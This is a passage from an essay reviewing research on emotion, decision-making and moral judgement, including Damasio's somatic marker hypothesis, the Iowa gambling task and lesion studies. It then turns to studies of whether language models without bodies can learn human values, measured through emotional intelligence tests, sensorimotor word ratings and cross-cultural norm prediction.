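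The P3b isn't specific to emotion, though. Vollberg and colleagues point out that, in a joint analysis, it depended on the size of the valence error, not on whether the surprise was pleasant or unpleasant. That would also fit a signal of attention or relevance. *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism* describes earlier research that links the broader P3 response to seeking rewards, and the feedback-related negativity to liking or disliking them once they arrive. On that reading, the feedback-related negativity, which Heffner and colleagues connect with money, is closer to pleasure than the P3 is.

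Evidence from brain scans is similarly mixed. Xu and colleagues found that feelings engaged the anterior insula, a region often associated with sensing the body, while receiving money activated part of the prefrontal cortex more strongly. The overall patterns of brain activity also differed between errors about feelings and errors about money. But in their preprint, a program trained on the scans identified errors about money during rejections with 72% accuracy, and identified errors about feelings no better than chance.

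Separate brain signals also wouldn't show that feelings improve predictions of what people do. Brown (2026), in *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding*, had 56 students choose among three slot machines, each always paired with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. The pictures changed how brain activity tracked errors in predicting wins and losses, but had little effect on how well the students played. Emotion ratings that predict behaviour are better evidence of what people value than a difference in brain activity that may not affect behaviour.

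### Wanting without liking

All the studies of the ultimatum game test feelings by how well they predict a choice made moments later. This is a reasonable test if choices show what people value, but older research on pleasure suggests that choices sometimes don't.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something, meaning feeling drawn to get it, from liking it once you have it. In experiments that began in the late 1980s, he and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the reward-related areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them through a tube. Yet when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as healthy rats do, and they still gaped at bitter tastes. They seemed to like sugar as much as ever but no longer did anything to get it.

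Most neuroscientists now accept that wanting and liking can occur separately in animals, and the distinction has influenced addiction research, where people may crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. A sceptic can object that licking the lips is a reflex and doesn't prove that a rat feels pleasure. The separation also looks less clear in humans. Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported in 2019 that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks it, so dopamine may contribute to some pleasures as well as to wanting.

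An observer who inferred the rats' values from their behavior would conclude that they no longer valued sugar. With people, the opposite mistake is probably more common. A man who opens a gambling app forty times a day clearly wants to, but he may enjoy few of those visits. A system that learned only from his choices would rank gambling high and offer him more of it. Asking him how each visit felt could reveal the difference between what he wants and what he enjoys.

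Replacing choices with pleasure as the measure of value would also be a mistake. A father who sits up all night with a sick child may neither crave nor enjoy it, yet few things matter more to him. A system can infer from a gap between wanting and liking that a choice needs explaining, but it has to find the explanation elsewhere, such as in the person's own reasons.

### Mistaken forecasts of feeling

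People also choose according to how they expect to feel, and their expectations can be wrong. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after getting tenure, a permanent post, or failing to get it. The professors expected a large difference in the first few years. But people who had recently failed to get tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had recently succeeded. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show how wrong any individual's forecast was.

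Researchers have since reported similar overestimates for many other events, but they disagree about how large the error is. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of it comes from how the questions are asked. Someone asked how she will feel after failing an exam thinks about the exam, but when later asked how she feels, she may report her general mood. Forecasts looked more accurate when both questions were clearly about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people still overestimate when the questions are clear.

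People can also get better at predicting their feelings. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) reanalysed data from 4,607 people and added four preregistered experiments with 1,806 more. Errors in predicting feelings shrank over repeated rounds, and the improvement carried over between a task about giving money and one about stealing it. But practice at a task didn't produce the same improvement unless people also reported how they felt. The improvement wasn't related to their social choices, so people may learn to predict their feelings better without changing what they do.

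An overestimate like the professors' needn't affect how a person ranks outcomes, because she will prefer tenure to losing her job whether the difference in happiness is large or small. It matters when she decides what to give up for tenure. Suppose a lecturer expects tenure to add 5 points to her happiness, and gives up her weekends to get it, which takes away 3. If tenure adds only 1 point, she ends up 2 points less happy. A system that inferred her values from this choice would conclude that tenure was worth at least 3 points to her, and might advise her to make similar sacrifices in future.

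That conclusion could still be correct if she wanted tenure for the freedom to choose her research rather than the happiness. Defenders of ideal preferences would test this by telling her how such decisions usually turn out and asking whether she would still give up her weekends. The test is sensible, but they could tell her this only because somebody had asked other people how they felt after the decision.

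## Whether choice and moral judgement fail when feeling is impaired

If people learn something about what they value from their feelings, those who lose some of their feelings should choose differently, and perhaps badly. Neurologists have looked for this effect in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The most famous is a man Antonio Damasio calls Elliot.

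### Elliot

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes Elliot, who was a good husband and father with a job in a business firm until a tumour the size of a small orange pressed on the front of his brain. Surgeons removed the tumour and the brain tissue it had damaged. Afterwards his IQ was still in the superior range, and his memory, language and knowledge of business seemed unharmed. But he needed prompting to get ready for work in the morning, and once there he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance. He lost that job and then others. He collected junk, ignored his friends' warnings about a disreputable business partner, and lost all his savings when their venture went bankrupt. He and his wife divorced, and a brief second marriage also ended in divorce.

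By the time Damasio met him, Elliot was living in the custody of a sibling, and officials had refused him disability benefits because he seemed intelligent and able-bodied. Damasio found him charming but cool and detached, even when they discussed potentially embarrassing events in his life.

Popular versions often get Elliot's story wrong. Other doctors found and removed his tumour before Damasio saw him, but the Los Angeles Times (1994) credited Damasio with both. Elliot also made plenty of choices, and many of the important ones were terrible. The website Silicon Canals claims that Damasio's patients "could reason indefinitely and choose nothing". Sutskever's version, in which such a man became extremely bad at making decisions, is closer to the truth. The idea that these patients could not choose probably comes from their trouble with minor decisions. *Economic and social values in the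 brain* quotes a case report on a patient called EVR, whom writers commonly identify with Elliot. According to the report, he might take hours to decide where to dine because he discussed each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

Elliot's case alone can't show that his lack of emotion caused his bad decisions. The tumour and the operation damaged both frontal lobes and destroyed the core of the right one. His detachment and his poor judgement could be separate effects of the same injury.

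### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio saw the same combination in other patients with ventromedial damage. They did well on tests of intelligence, memory, language and attention, but they made ruinous personal decisions and showed little emotion where one would expect it. He concluded by elimination that the loss of emotion was an important part of the problem. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, sets out how emotion might normally help. "Somatic" means bodily, and the mechanism works roughly like this:

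1. A person experiences a situation together with an emotion, which changes the state of the body. For example, a smooth-talking partner cheats her, and her stomach tightens when she finds out.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. When another smooth talker offers her a deal, the link reactivates the pattern. The body itself may change and send signals back to the brain, which Damasio calls the "body loop". Or the brain areas that represent the body may adopt the pattern directly, without any change in the body, which he calls the "as if body loop".
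4. The pattern marks the deal as bad. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing.
5. She rejects the deal quickly and can reason carefully about the few options that remain.

Without markers, the options look about equally good, and the person has to work through them by logic alone. Damasio expects this to be slow and prone to error, but he also regards random and impulsive decisions as a related pattern. The hypothesis can therefore explain both the hours Elliot spent choosing a restaurant and his rash investments. This breadth makes it attractive, but it also means that case histories can hardly count against it, so it needed a laboratory test.

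### Four decks of cards

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others devised a test now known as the Iowa gambling task. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance. The table shows what ten cards from each deck bring, using the payoffs in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025).

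| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 each | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more on each card but lose money in the long run. Damasio reports that 44 healthy people tried all the decks, gradually moved towards C and D, and came out ahead. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing mainly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

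The patients drew from the bad decks more often than a player choosing at random would. Under the usual model of noisy choice, this would imply that they liked those decks, although they had no apparent wish to lose.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and so gives a rough measure of arousal. After playing for a while, healthy players began to show a response in the few seconds before they drew from a bad deck. The patients never developed this response, although they reacted normally when they lost money. In another experiment, pictures of mutilation and disaster produced no response in patients with ventromedial damage, but a sudden loud noise did. The patients could therefore still react physically, but they seemed not to react to the meaning of a picture or to a loss that hadn't happened yet.

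### What players know and what they have to unlearn

Damasio considered whether the skin responses might instead occur because healthy players first work out which decks are bad and then become nervous about them. He thought this less likely, partly because the responses seemed to begin before players could say anything about the decks. However, Tiago Maia and James McClelland later questioned players more closely and found that they usually knew enough about the decks to choose at least as well as they did. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, asked about the decks after every ten cards while recording skin conductance. They concluded that players' choices improved after they gained knowledge, not after their skin began to respond differently to good and bad decks.

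Defenders of the hypothesis can accept much of this. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* points out that critics seem to assume that the markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning, and Damasio claims neither. But if conscious knowledge is enough to explain good play, the skin responses no longer show that the body contributes anything. The defenders' better argument is that some patients could say which decks were bad and still drew from them. Knowledge was evidently not enough for these patients, and their loss of feeling might explain why.

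Another criticism is that the game tests whether people can give up a first impression. The big penalty in deck B comes on the ninth card. The first eight cards from B gain a player $800, compared with $400 from D, so B looks twice as good. To do well after that, players must drop a choice that used to pay, which is called reversal learning. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes an experiment in which Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

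Bechara and colleagues replied that a bodily "stop signal" might make reversal learning possible. In another study that Wright and Rakow describe, people with schizophrenia played the ordinary game as well as healthy people, but those with the most severe negative symptoms did little better than chance when the good decks later changed. This suggests someone can do well at the game despite being poor at reversal learning. But the result with reordered decks is stronger evidence about ventromedial damage, because the people who improved had that damage.

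Damasio's group had tried a version in which every card carried a penalty and the rewards came unpredictably. The patients still chose badly, which suggests they weren't simply greedy for rewards or indifferent to losses. But this version doesn't answer Fellows and Farah's objection, because players still had to look past what each deck offered at first.

Healthy people don't always play well either. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a review which found that participants in 13 of 17 studies chose the bad deck B as often as the good deck D. Many people seem to care more about how often they lose than about how much. So drawing often from deck B isn't in itself a sign of impaired emotion.

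Wright and Rakow tested the role of the body in a simpler game. Players chose between two machines that gave either +10 or −10 points. One gave +10 in half of rounds. In the first study, the other gave +10 in 70% of rounds for 40 rounds (an average gain of 4 points a round), and then in 30% (an average loss of 4). The 36 players learned which machine was better and adapted, though less fully, when the better machine changed. Their skin conductance before a choice didn't reliably predict whether they would choose well, and a second study with 36 people had the same result. Both samples were small, and Wright and Rakow call for very large ones. They also note that a search of 3,999 articles mentioning the Iowa task found only 20 studies that had used skin responses before a choice to test the hypothesis in people without a clinical condition.

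Ventromedial damage doesn't make every kind of decision worse. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* compared 17 patients with damage in and around this region with 33 healthy people, and found the patients less biased. The patients do have difficulties in everyday life, but these experiments don't establish that missing bodily signals cause them.

### Choosing without signals from the body

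Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, accepts that emotion is central to choice but denies that it needs feedback from the body. He defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishments, where a reward is anything an animal will work for. In his theory, the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, estimates how rewarding something is and quickly revises the estimate when circumstances change. Reversal learning is then part of emotion, so the patients' problem could still be emotional even if Fellows and Farah's explanation of the gambling results is correct.

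Rolls argues that once the brain has evaluated an option, sending the result out to the body and then measuring the body's reaction would be inefficient and add noise. Bodily reactions are also too similar to account for the variety of emotions. Measurements of heart rate, sweating, breathing and hormones may roughly distinguish anger from fear, but not much more. Injections of adrenaline can make an emotion stronger, but the situation determines which emotion it is. In one experiment, people injected with adrenaline became angry when an actor insulted their parents and happy when an actor played with a hula hoop.

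People whose brains receive fewer signals from the body provide a more direct test. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the Iowa task to people with complete tetraplegia from a neck injury. These participants chose much the same cards as healthy people and won about as much. But their brains could still receive signals from their internal organs through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, and through hormones in the blood.

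Pure autonomic failure is a disease in which the nerves that control automatic responses such as heart rate and sweating degenerate. Heims and colleagues report in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) that people with this condition did as well as healthy people on the Iowa task, at recognising emotional faces and on tests of social understanding. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which the researchers thought needed confirmation. Similarly, *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* cites reports that people with facial paralysis have normal emotional experiences. By contrast, an early study by Bechara and others found that people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, drew too many cards from the bad decks, but it appeared only as a conference abstract.

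Damasio can explain most of the negative results with the "as if" loop. If the brain can imitate a bodily state, people don't need signals from the body when they choose. He already suspected in 1996 that people used the "as if" loop more often than the body loop. But this explanation makes the hypothesis mainly a claim about how the brain represents the body. Rolls thinks even this claim is unlikely, though he acknowledges a finding that patients with more damage to the areas that represent the body reported greater changes in their emotions. He suggests that the damage may also have disrupted the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex.

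Linquist and Bartol's *Two Myths about Somatic Markers* distinguishes the research on brain damage, which suggests that emotions have a key role in practical decisions, from the somatic marker hypothesis, which proposes a mechanism for that role in typical people. The evidence for the role is considerably better than for the mechanism. Critics can therefore cite the patients' histories to argue that alignment research neglects emotion, but these histories give little support to the claim that valuing requires a body.

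However, these studies don't show that the body is irrelevant to how people come to value things. Pure autonomic failure usually begins in middle age, after patients have felt their hearts race for decades, and Heims and colleagues suggest that established habits may protect them. Nobody has tested people who never had signals from their bodies, and such a test seems infeasible.

### Killing one person to save several

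In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues, including Damasio, tested whether ventromedial damage also changes moral judgements. They gave six patients short hypothetical stories. In one, the captain of a damaged submarine doesn't have enough oxygen for everyone and can save the crew only by shooting an injured man who is going to die anyway. In another, pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. The patients approved of such killings more often than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain did.

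Psychologists call these answers "utilitarian" because they favour the option that saves the most lives, but the word can mislead. Patil and Silani (2014) explain in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* that someone may approve of the push after weighing the deaths carefully, or because the thought of pushing a man to his death doesn't upset her much. The second explanation seems to fit the patients. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas were less likely to approve of the harm, while patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response before approving of it.

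Their moral judgement didn't collapse, however. They rejected selfish cruelty as healthy people do, such as a driver leaving a bleeding hiker by the road to keep blood off the leather seats. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain damage studies, reports that such patients usually judge moral questions normally unless the case involves personally causing someone serious physical harm. They also give too little weight to intentions. If a man puts what he believes is poison in a colleague's coffee and it turns out to be sugar, they tend to focus on the fact that nobody was hurt.

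Blunted emotion doesn't fully explain the patients' behaviour, because they can also be unusually touchy. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that they reject more unfair offers than other people in the ultimatum game. A person who felt little should take the money. The patients may react differently in the game and in moral dilemmas partly because the game has real consequences and the dilemmas are imaginary. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, suggest that the region helps to regulate emotions. Impaired regulation might explain the angry rejections, but it less easily explains why the patients react so little to the thought of killing someone.

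### The opposite pattern after damage to the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is important for memory and for imagining scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave 50 stories to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men. Nearly all the stories were worded as in the study by Koenigs and colleagues, and 13 were hard dilemmas like the one on the submarine. For comparison, the table also includes Koenigs's six patients. The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differed.

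| Group | People | Average approval in the hard dilemmas | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal damage | 5 | 33.8% | 13.9 |
| Healthy men | 11 | 65.0% | 18.6 |
| Ventromedial damage (Koenigs) | 6 | 70.5% | 29.4 |

The men with hippocampal damage approved of about four killings out of 13, and the healthy men approved of between eight and nine. The two groups gave similar answers to the other stories, so the patients could follow the plots. The patients said they relied on gut feeling. The healthy men said they also felt horror at first, but then pictured the scene in detail and thought about the lives they would save. McCormick and colleagues conclude that the patients usually went by their horror because they couldn't vividly imagine what would happen next.

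This account is plausible, but these patients' skin responses were stronger than the healthy men's for every kind of story, including one about harvesting turnips, so the patients may simply have been more tense throughout. The patients with ventromedial damage approved of only slightly more killings than McCormick's healthy men did. Koenigs and colleagues had compared them with other people, who approved less often. If healthy groups differ this much, the answers of six patients are weak evidence about what any one brain region does.

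The results count against the simple idea that more feeling makes for better moral judgement. The men with hippocampal damage had strong feelings but apparently found it hard to consider anything else. Whether they judged worse or better than the healthy men depends on whether the captain should kill to save his crew, which the experiment can't settle.

### Alexithymia and psychopathy

People without brain damage also differ in how much they feel for others. Patil and Silani studied alexithymia, a trait that includes difficulty in identifying and describing one's feelings. They had 331 Italian speakers fill in questionnaires online and rate how appropriate it would be to push the man in front of the trolley. People who scored higher on alexithymia rated the push as more appropriate, and a statistical analysis linked this to lower concern for others. The study relied on self-reports and a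 single dilemma of this kind, and it can't show that low concern caused the difference.

Shallow emotion is also a feature of psychopathy. Patil and Silani cite several studies in which prisoners with psychopathy, and people outside prison with psychopathic traits, were more willing than others to approve of personally harming someone for the greater good.

Philosophers have taken particular interest in whether psychopaths understand the difference between moral rules and conventions. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would then be fine. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopaths in secure hospitals in Britain didn't draw this distinction as other patients did. They treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed, so the result may be weaker evidence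 than it first seemed that people need normal emotions to grasp morality.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving 109 prisoners a list of acts and telling them how many of the acts other people considered wrong regardless of the rules. The prisoners therefore couldn't look good by condemning everything. Their overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, although the part of the score that measures emotional deficits did to some extent. Psychopaths can apparently tell which acts others regard as wrong, at least well enough for this kind of test, so their indifference to those wrongs needs an explanation other than ignorance.

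### Disgust from a bitter drink

Other experiments made healthy people feel an emotion unrelated to the act they were judging. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz had people drink something bitter, something sweet or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged moral offences more harshly. Other researchers reported similar effects from bad smells, dirty desks and disgusting films. Prinz uses such findings to defend his sentimentalism.

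The effect turned out to be small or non-existent. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 experiments and found that disgust made judgements harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The difference vanished when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Simone Schnall and others, who had run some of the original experiments, replied that the effect should appear mainly in people who pay close attention to their bodies. David Johnson and colleagues then repeated one of those experiments with many more participants and found no effect even in such people. In 2020 a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with the bitter drink on more than 1,000 people and couldn't reproduce its result either.

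These failures undermine the claim that any passing emotion can change a moral verdict. They leave open whether disgust at an act influences how people judge that act, because the disgust in the experiments came from a drink. People may be fairly good at keeping such unrelated feelings out of their judgements. Sentimentalists such as D'Arms and Jacobson should welcome this, because disgust at a drink isn't a fitting response to someone else's theft. It should also encourage anyone who wants to learn values from people's emotions, since it suggests that unrelated feelings won't much affect an annotator's moral verdicts.

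### Causing a judgement and constituting a value

*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* concludes that emotions appear to cause at least some moral judgements. The dilemma studies moderately support this claim, but only for a narrow class of cases. Rationalists such as Eggers can still accept the claim, because an emotion can cause a judgement without being part of it.

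If moral judgements consisted of emotions, people with blunted emotions should make fewer moral judgements or make them half-heartedly. Yet patients with ventromedial damage firmly reject leaving the hiker by the road. A sentimentalist could answer that these patients still have some emotions, as their angry rejections of unfair offers suggest. Or she could say that they only repeat what they once learned, like someone who calls a wine excellent because the guidebook does. The first answer is reasonable, but the second is hard to test because it could explain away any judgement a person makes without feeling.

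The evidence bears even less directly on what makes something valuable. Suppose a man used to feel horror at the thought of pushing someone off a bridge, but feels nothing about it after a brain injury. If he has permanently lost the disposition to feel anger or guilt about such acts, Prinz would have to say that his values have changed. D'Arms and Jacobson could say that horror is still fitting but he can no longer feel it. Both views predict the same questionnaire answers and the same flat skin response, so no lesion study can show which is right.

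Elliot may likewise have stopped caring about his savings, or he may still have cared but been unable to let the thought of losing them influence his decision when his partner proposed a deal. An assistant that inferred his values from his choices would have helped him invest. One that asked him about the likely consequences might have had good reason to hesitate, because Damasio reports that patients like him can still describe such consequences in the laboratory. But Elliot's friends did warn him, and he invested anyway.

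Emotion might also matter more for acquiring values than for using them. Patients like Elliot had normal feelings while growing up, and they still knew social rules after the damage. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly towards other people despite normal basic intelligence, and unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. They may have lacked the feelings through which children normally learn moral rules. But they also failed to learn from punishment more generally, and two cases are too few to show which problem came first.

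## Whether a system without feelings or a body can learn human values

Adults whose feelings are blunted by brain damage often retain the social rules they learned before it. A language model has no earlier life with feelings to draw on. Enactivists would say it can't share human values at all, because nothing is at stake for it. But sharing values involves several abilities, and a system might have some without the others.

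### Predicting, applying and being moved

Suppose Ana, who is afraid of her violent uncle, asks her AI assistant to post some photographs online. The assistant can predict what she values if it can tell that she would be frightened to learn her uncle had her address. It can apply that knowledge if it warns her that one photograph shows her street sign, even though she has never mentioned photographs as a risk. It is moved by the knowledge if it protects her even when its instructions or training give it some reason not to.

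"Being moved" can simply mean that Ana's safety reliably guides what the assistant does, which is what Ana needs. It can also mean that the assistant feels something as well, such as worry. This second sense requires feelings by definition, so the open question is whether the rest of learning human values requires them too.

### What text records and what it leaves out

People write a great deal about what they felt, what caused it and what they did next, in novels, diaries, advice columns and arguments on internet forums. A system trained to predict such text has to learn, for instance, that people who lose a parent often feel guilty as well as sad. *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT about meaning, grants that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that lets people connect words with things in the world. It suggests that some of the models' apparent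 depth may nevertheless come from constraints inherent in human language at scale.

According to theories of grounded cognition, by contrast, the meaning of a word depends partly on experience, so that "flower" brings back a scent and the feel of petals. Text also leaves out much of what every reader already knows from having a body, such as how it feels to walk downstairs in the dark. A system that learned only from text might know that people dislike pain and still misjudge how much a stiff shoulder matters to someone who has to dress a toddler every morning.

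If text is enough for learning human values, models should eventually do about as well on questions about the body as on others. Otherwise, they should do worse the more a question concerns the body, and more text shouldn't help much.

### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests designed for people. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each question describes a situation and offers a choice of answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to decide whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took every test ten times. The human scores used for comparison come from the studies that introduced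 the tests.

| What the test asks | Average of the six models | Average of people |
|---|---|---|
| What someone in a distressing situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| What someone probably feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone is feeling | 85% | 67% |
| Which thoughts would help with one's own emotion at work | 86% | 56% |
| What to do about another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

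The researchers ran these tests in December 2024 and January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of the limits of current models. The questions for three of the tests are publicly available, and some of them may have been in the models' training data. That probably doesn't fully explain the scores, because the models did best on the test about one's own emotions, whose questions are under copyright.

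ChatGPT-4 could also write new questions with realistic situations, but it had little control over how hard they were. When 467 people took an original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. These averages were close only because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. People scored 93% on its version of the first test in the table, compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on its version of the test about pairs of emotions, compared with 68% on the original.

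The tests measure agreement with experts and psychological theories, which isn't quite the same as knowing what people feel. In one question, a colleague starts crying as he tells you he is losing his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. A theory of conflict management determines the right answer. Someone who would cancel the meeting loses the mark if the theory favours a compromise, even if she understands how her colleague feels. The human average of 45% on that test may therefore partly reflect disagreement with the theory.

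A person's own report would be a better standard, but it can differ from what others see. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the output of emotion-recognition models trained on observers' judgements with speakers' reports of their own feelings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models reached about 0.3 for valence and about 0 for arousal. When speakers talked about something personally significant, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. These models were not chatbots, and the result may not carry over to chatbots. But the higher agreement on personally significant topics is encouraging for value learning, because a system most needs to be right about the things that matter most to people.

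Recognising a feeling and responding well to it are different skills in newer chatbots. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that those which excelled at perceiving emotion often failed to stay empathetic during a conversation. *AttuneBench* (2026) ranked 11 models on how well they tracked feelings, inferred behaviour, predicted preferences and composed replies, and the rankings were largely independent of one another. A high score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model can respond well to someone who is upset.

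### Words about the body

The argument about grounding predicts a particular pattern of failure. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to rate about 4,400 English words on scales that thousands of people had already used. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word through a given sense or movement.

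People also disagree in such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings matched one person's ratings less closely than another person's ratings did. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were a worse match.

| Kind of scale | Example for "flower" | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness and similar | How arousing is it? | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
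| Senses | How much do people experience it by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How much do people experience it by moving the torso? | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The overall pattern fits the argument about grounding, but GPT-4 did well on the first row, which matters most for learning values. Its ratings of valence correlated with people's at 0.93, although the figure for arousal was only 0.64. Its ratings of how much people experience a word through sensations inside the body were also nearly as close to one person's ratings as another person's were. GPT-3.5 did much worse on that scale, and since neither model has a body, something else must explain the difference. Training on images may be part of the explanation, because GPT-4 had trained on pictures as well as text and improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision.

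These models are from 2023, and later work suggests that training can close much of the gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of words. They then used the model's ratings of other words to calculate how similar each pair was, and compared these similarities with those calculated from people's ratings. Training raised the correlation between the two from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. But training on a question-and-answer version of the task helped much less, so the model had partly learned how to do a particular kind of task. GPT-4o-mini didn't need a body to learn this information, although it came from people who have bodies.

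*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports a different kind of gap in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated nouns on 14 scales, such as emotion, morality and touch. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, whereas the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.87.

They also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into bodily experience, emotions and inner states, social matters and verbal associations, then compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.30, while the correlation between two groups of people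 would be about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and larger models did no better. The people had responded to German words and the models to English translations, but a second experiment with other words gave nearly the same result.

So these models can rate how closely a word relates to emotion when asked, but they don't mention emotion where people would. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot to help her sell her late father's house might get good advice about estate agents but no suggestion that she keep some of his things before clearing it. The same chatbot might answer very well if she asked what she would miss.

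It is less clear that the lack of a body causes this. Chlapanis and colleagues found that the models were moderately closer to people before the training that turns them into assistants, so developers may be widening the gap by rewarding a certain style of answer.

### Norms in one society and in ninety

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 accounted for 89% of the variation in Americans' average ratings of how acceptable everyday behaviours are, and GPT-5 for 91%. Nearly every individual person was less accurate than the models, which suggests that predicting this kind of approval does not require feelings.

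The results are much worse for differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as kissing and reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. The models estimated each society's average ratings, and the differences between societies in their estimates were less than half as large as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

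Asking in the local language helped a little. But none of the four models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over behaviour they find vulgar.

Having a body would help little with this task. A Norwegian with a full range of feelings would also have to learn from someone how Algerian manners differ from Saudi ones. Eriksson and colleagues compared the models with surveys, not with people guessing about foreign countries, so the models may still be better than most people. The models' errors seem to come more from gaps in the written record, or from failing to use what is there, than from lacking feelings or a body. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues,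 2025) reports a similar weakness in four models that estimated the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models captured the influence of income and health, but were less accurate for countries that appear less in their training data.

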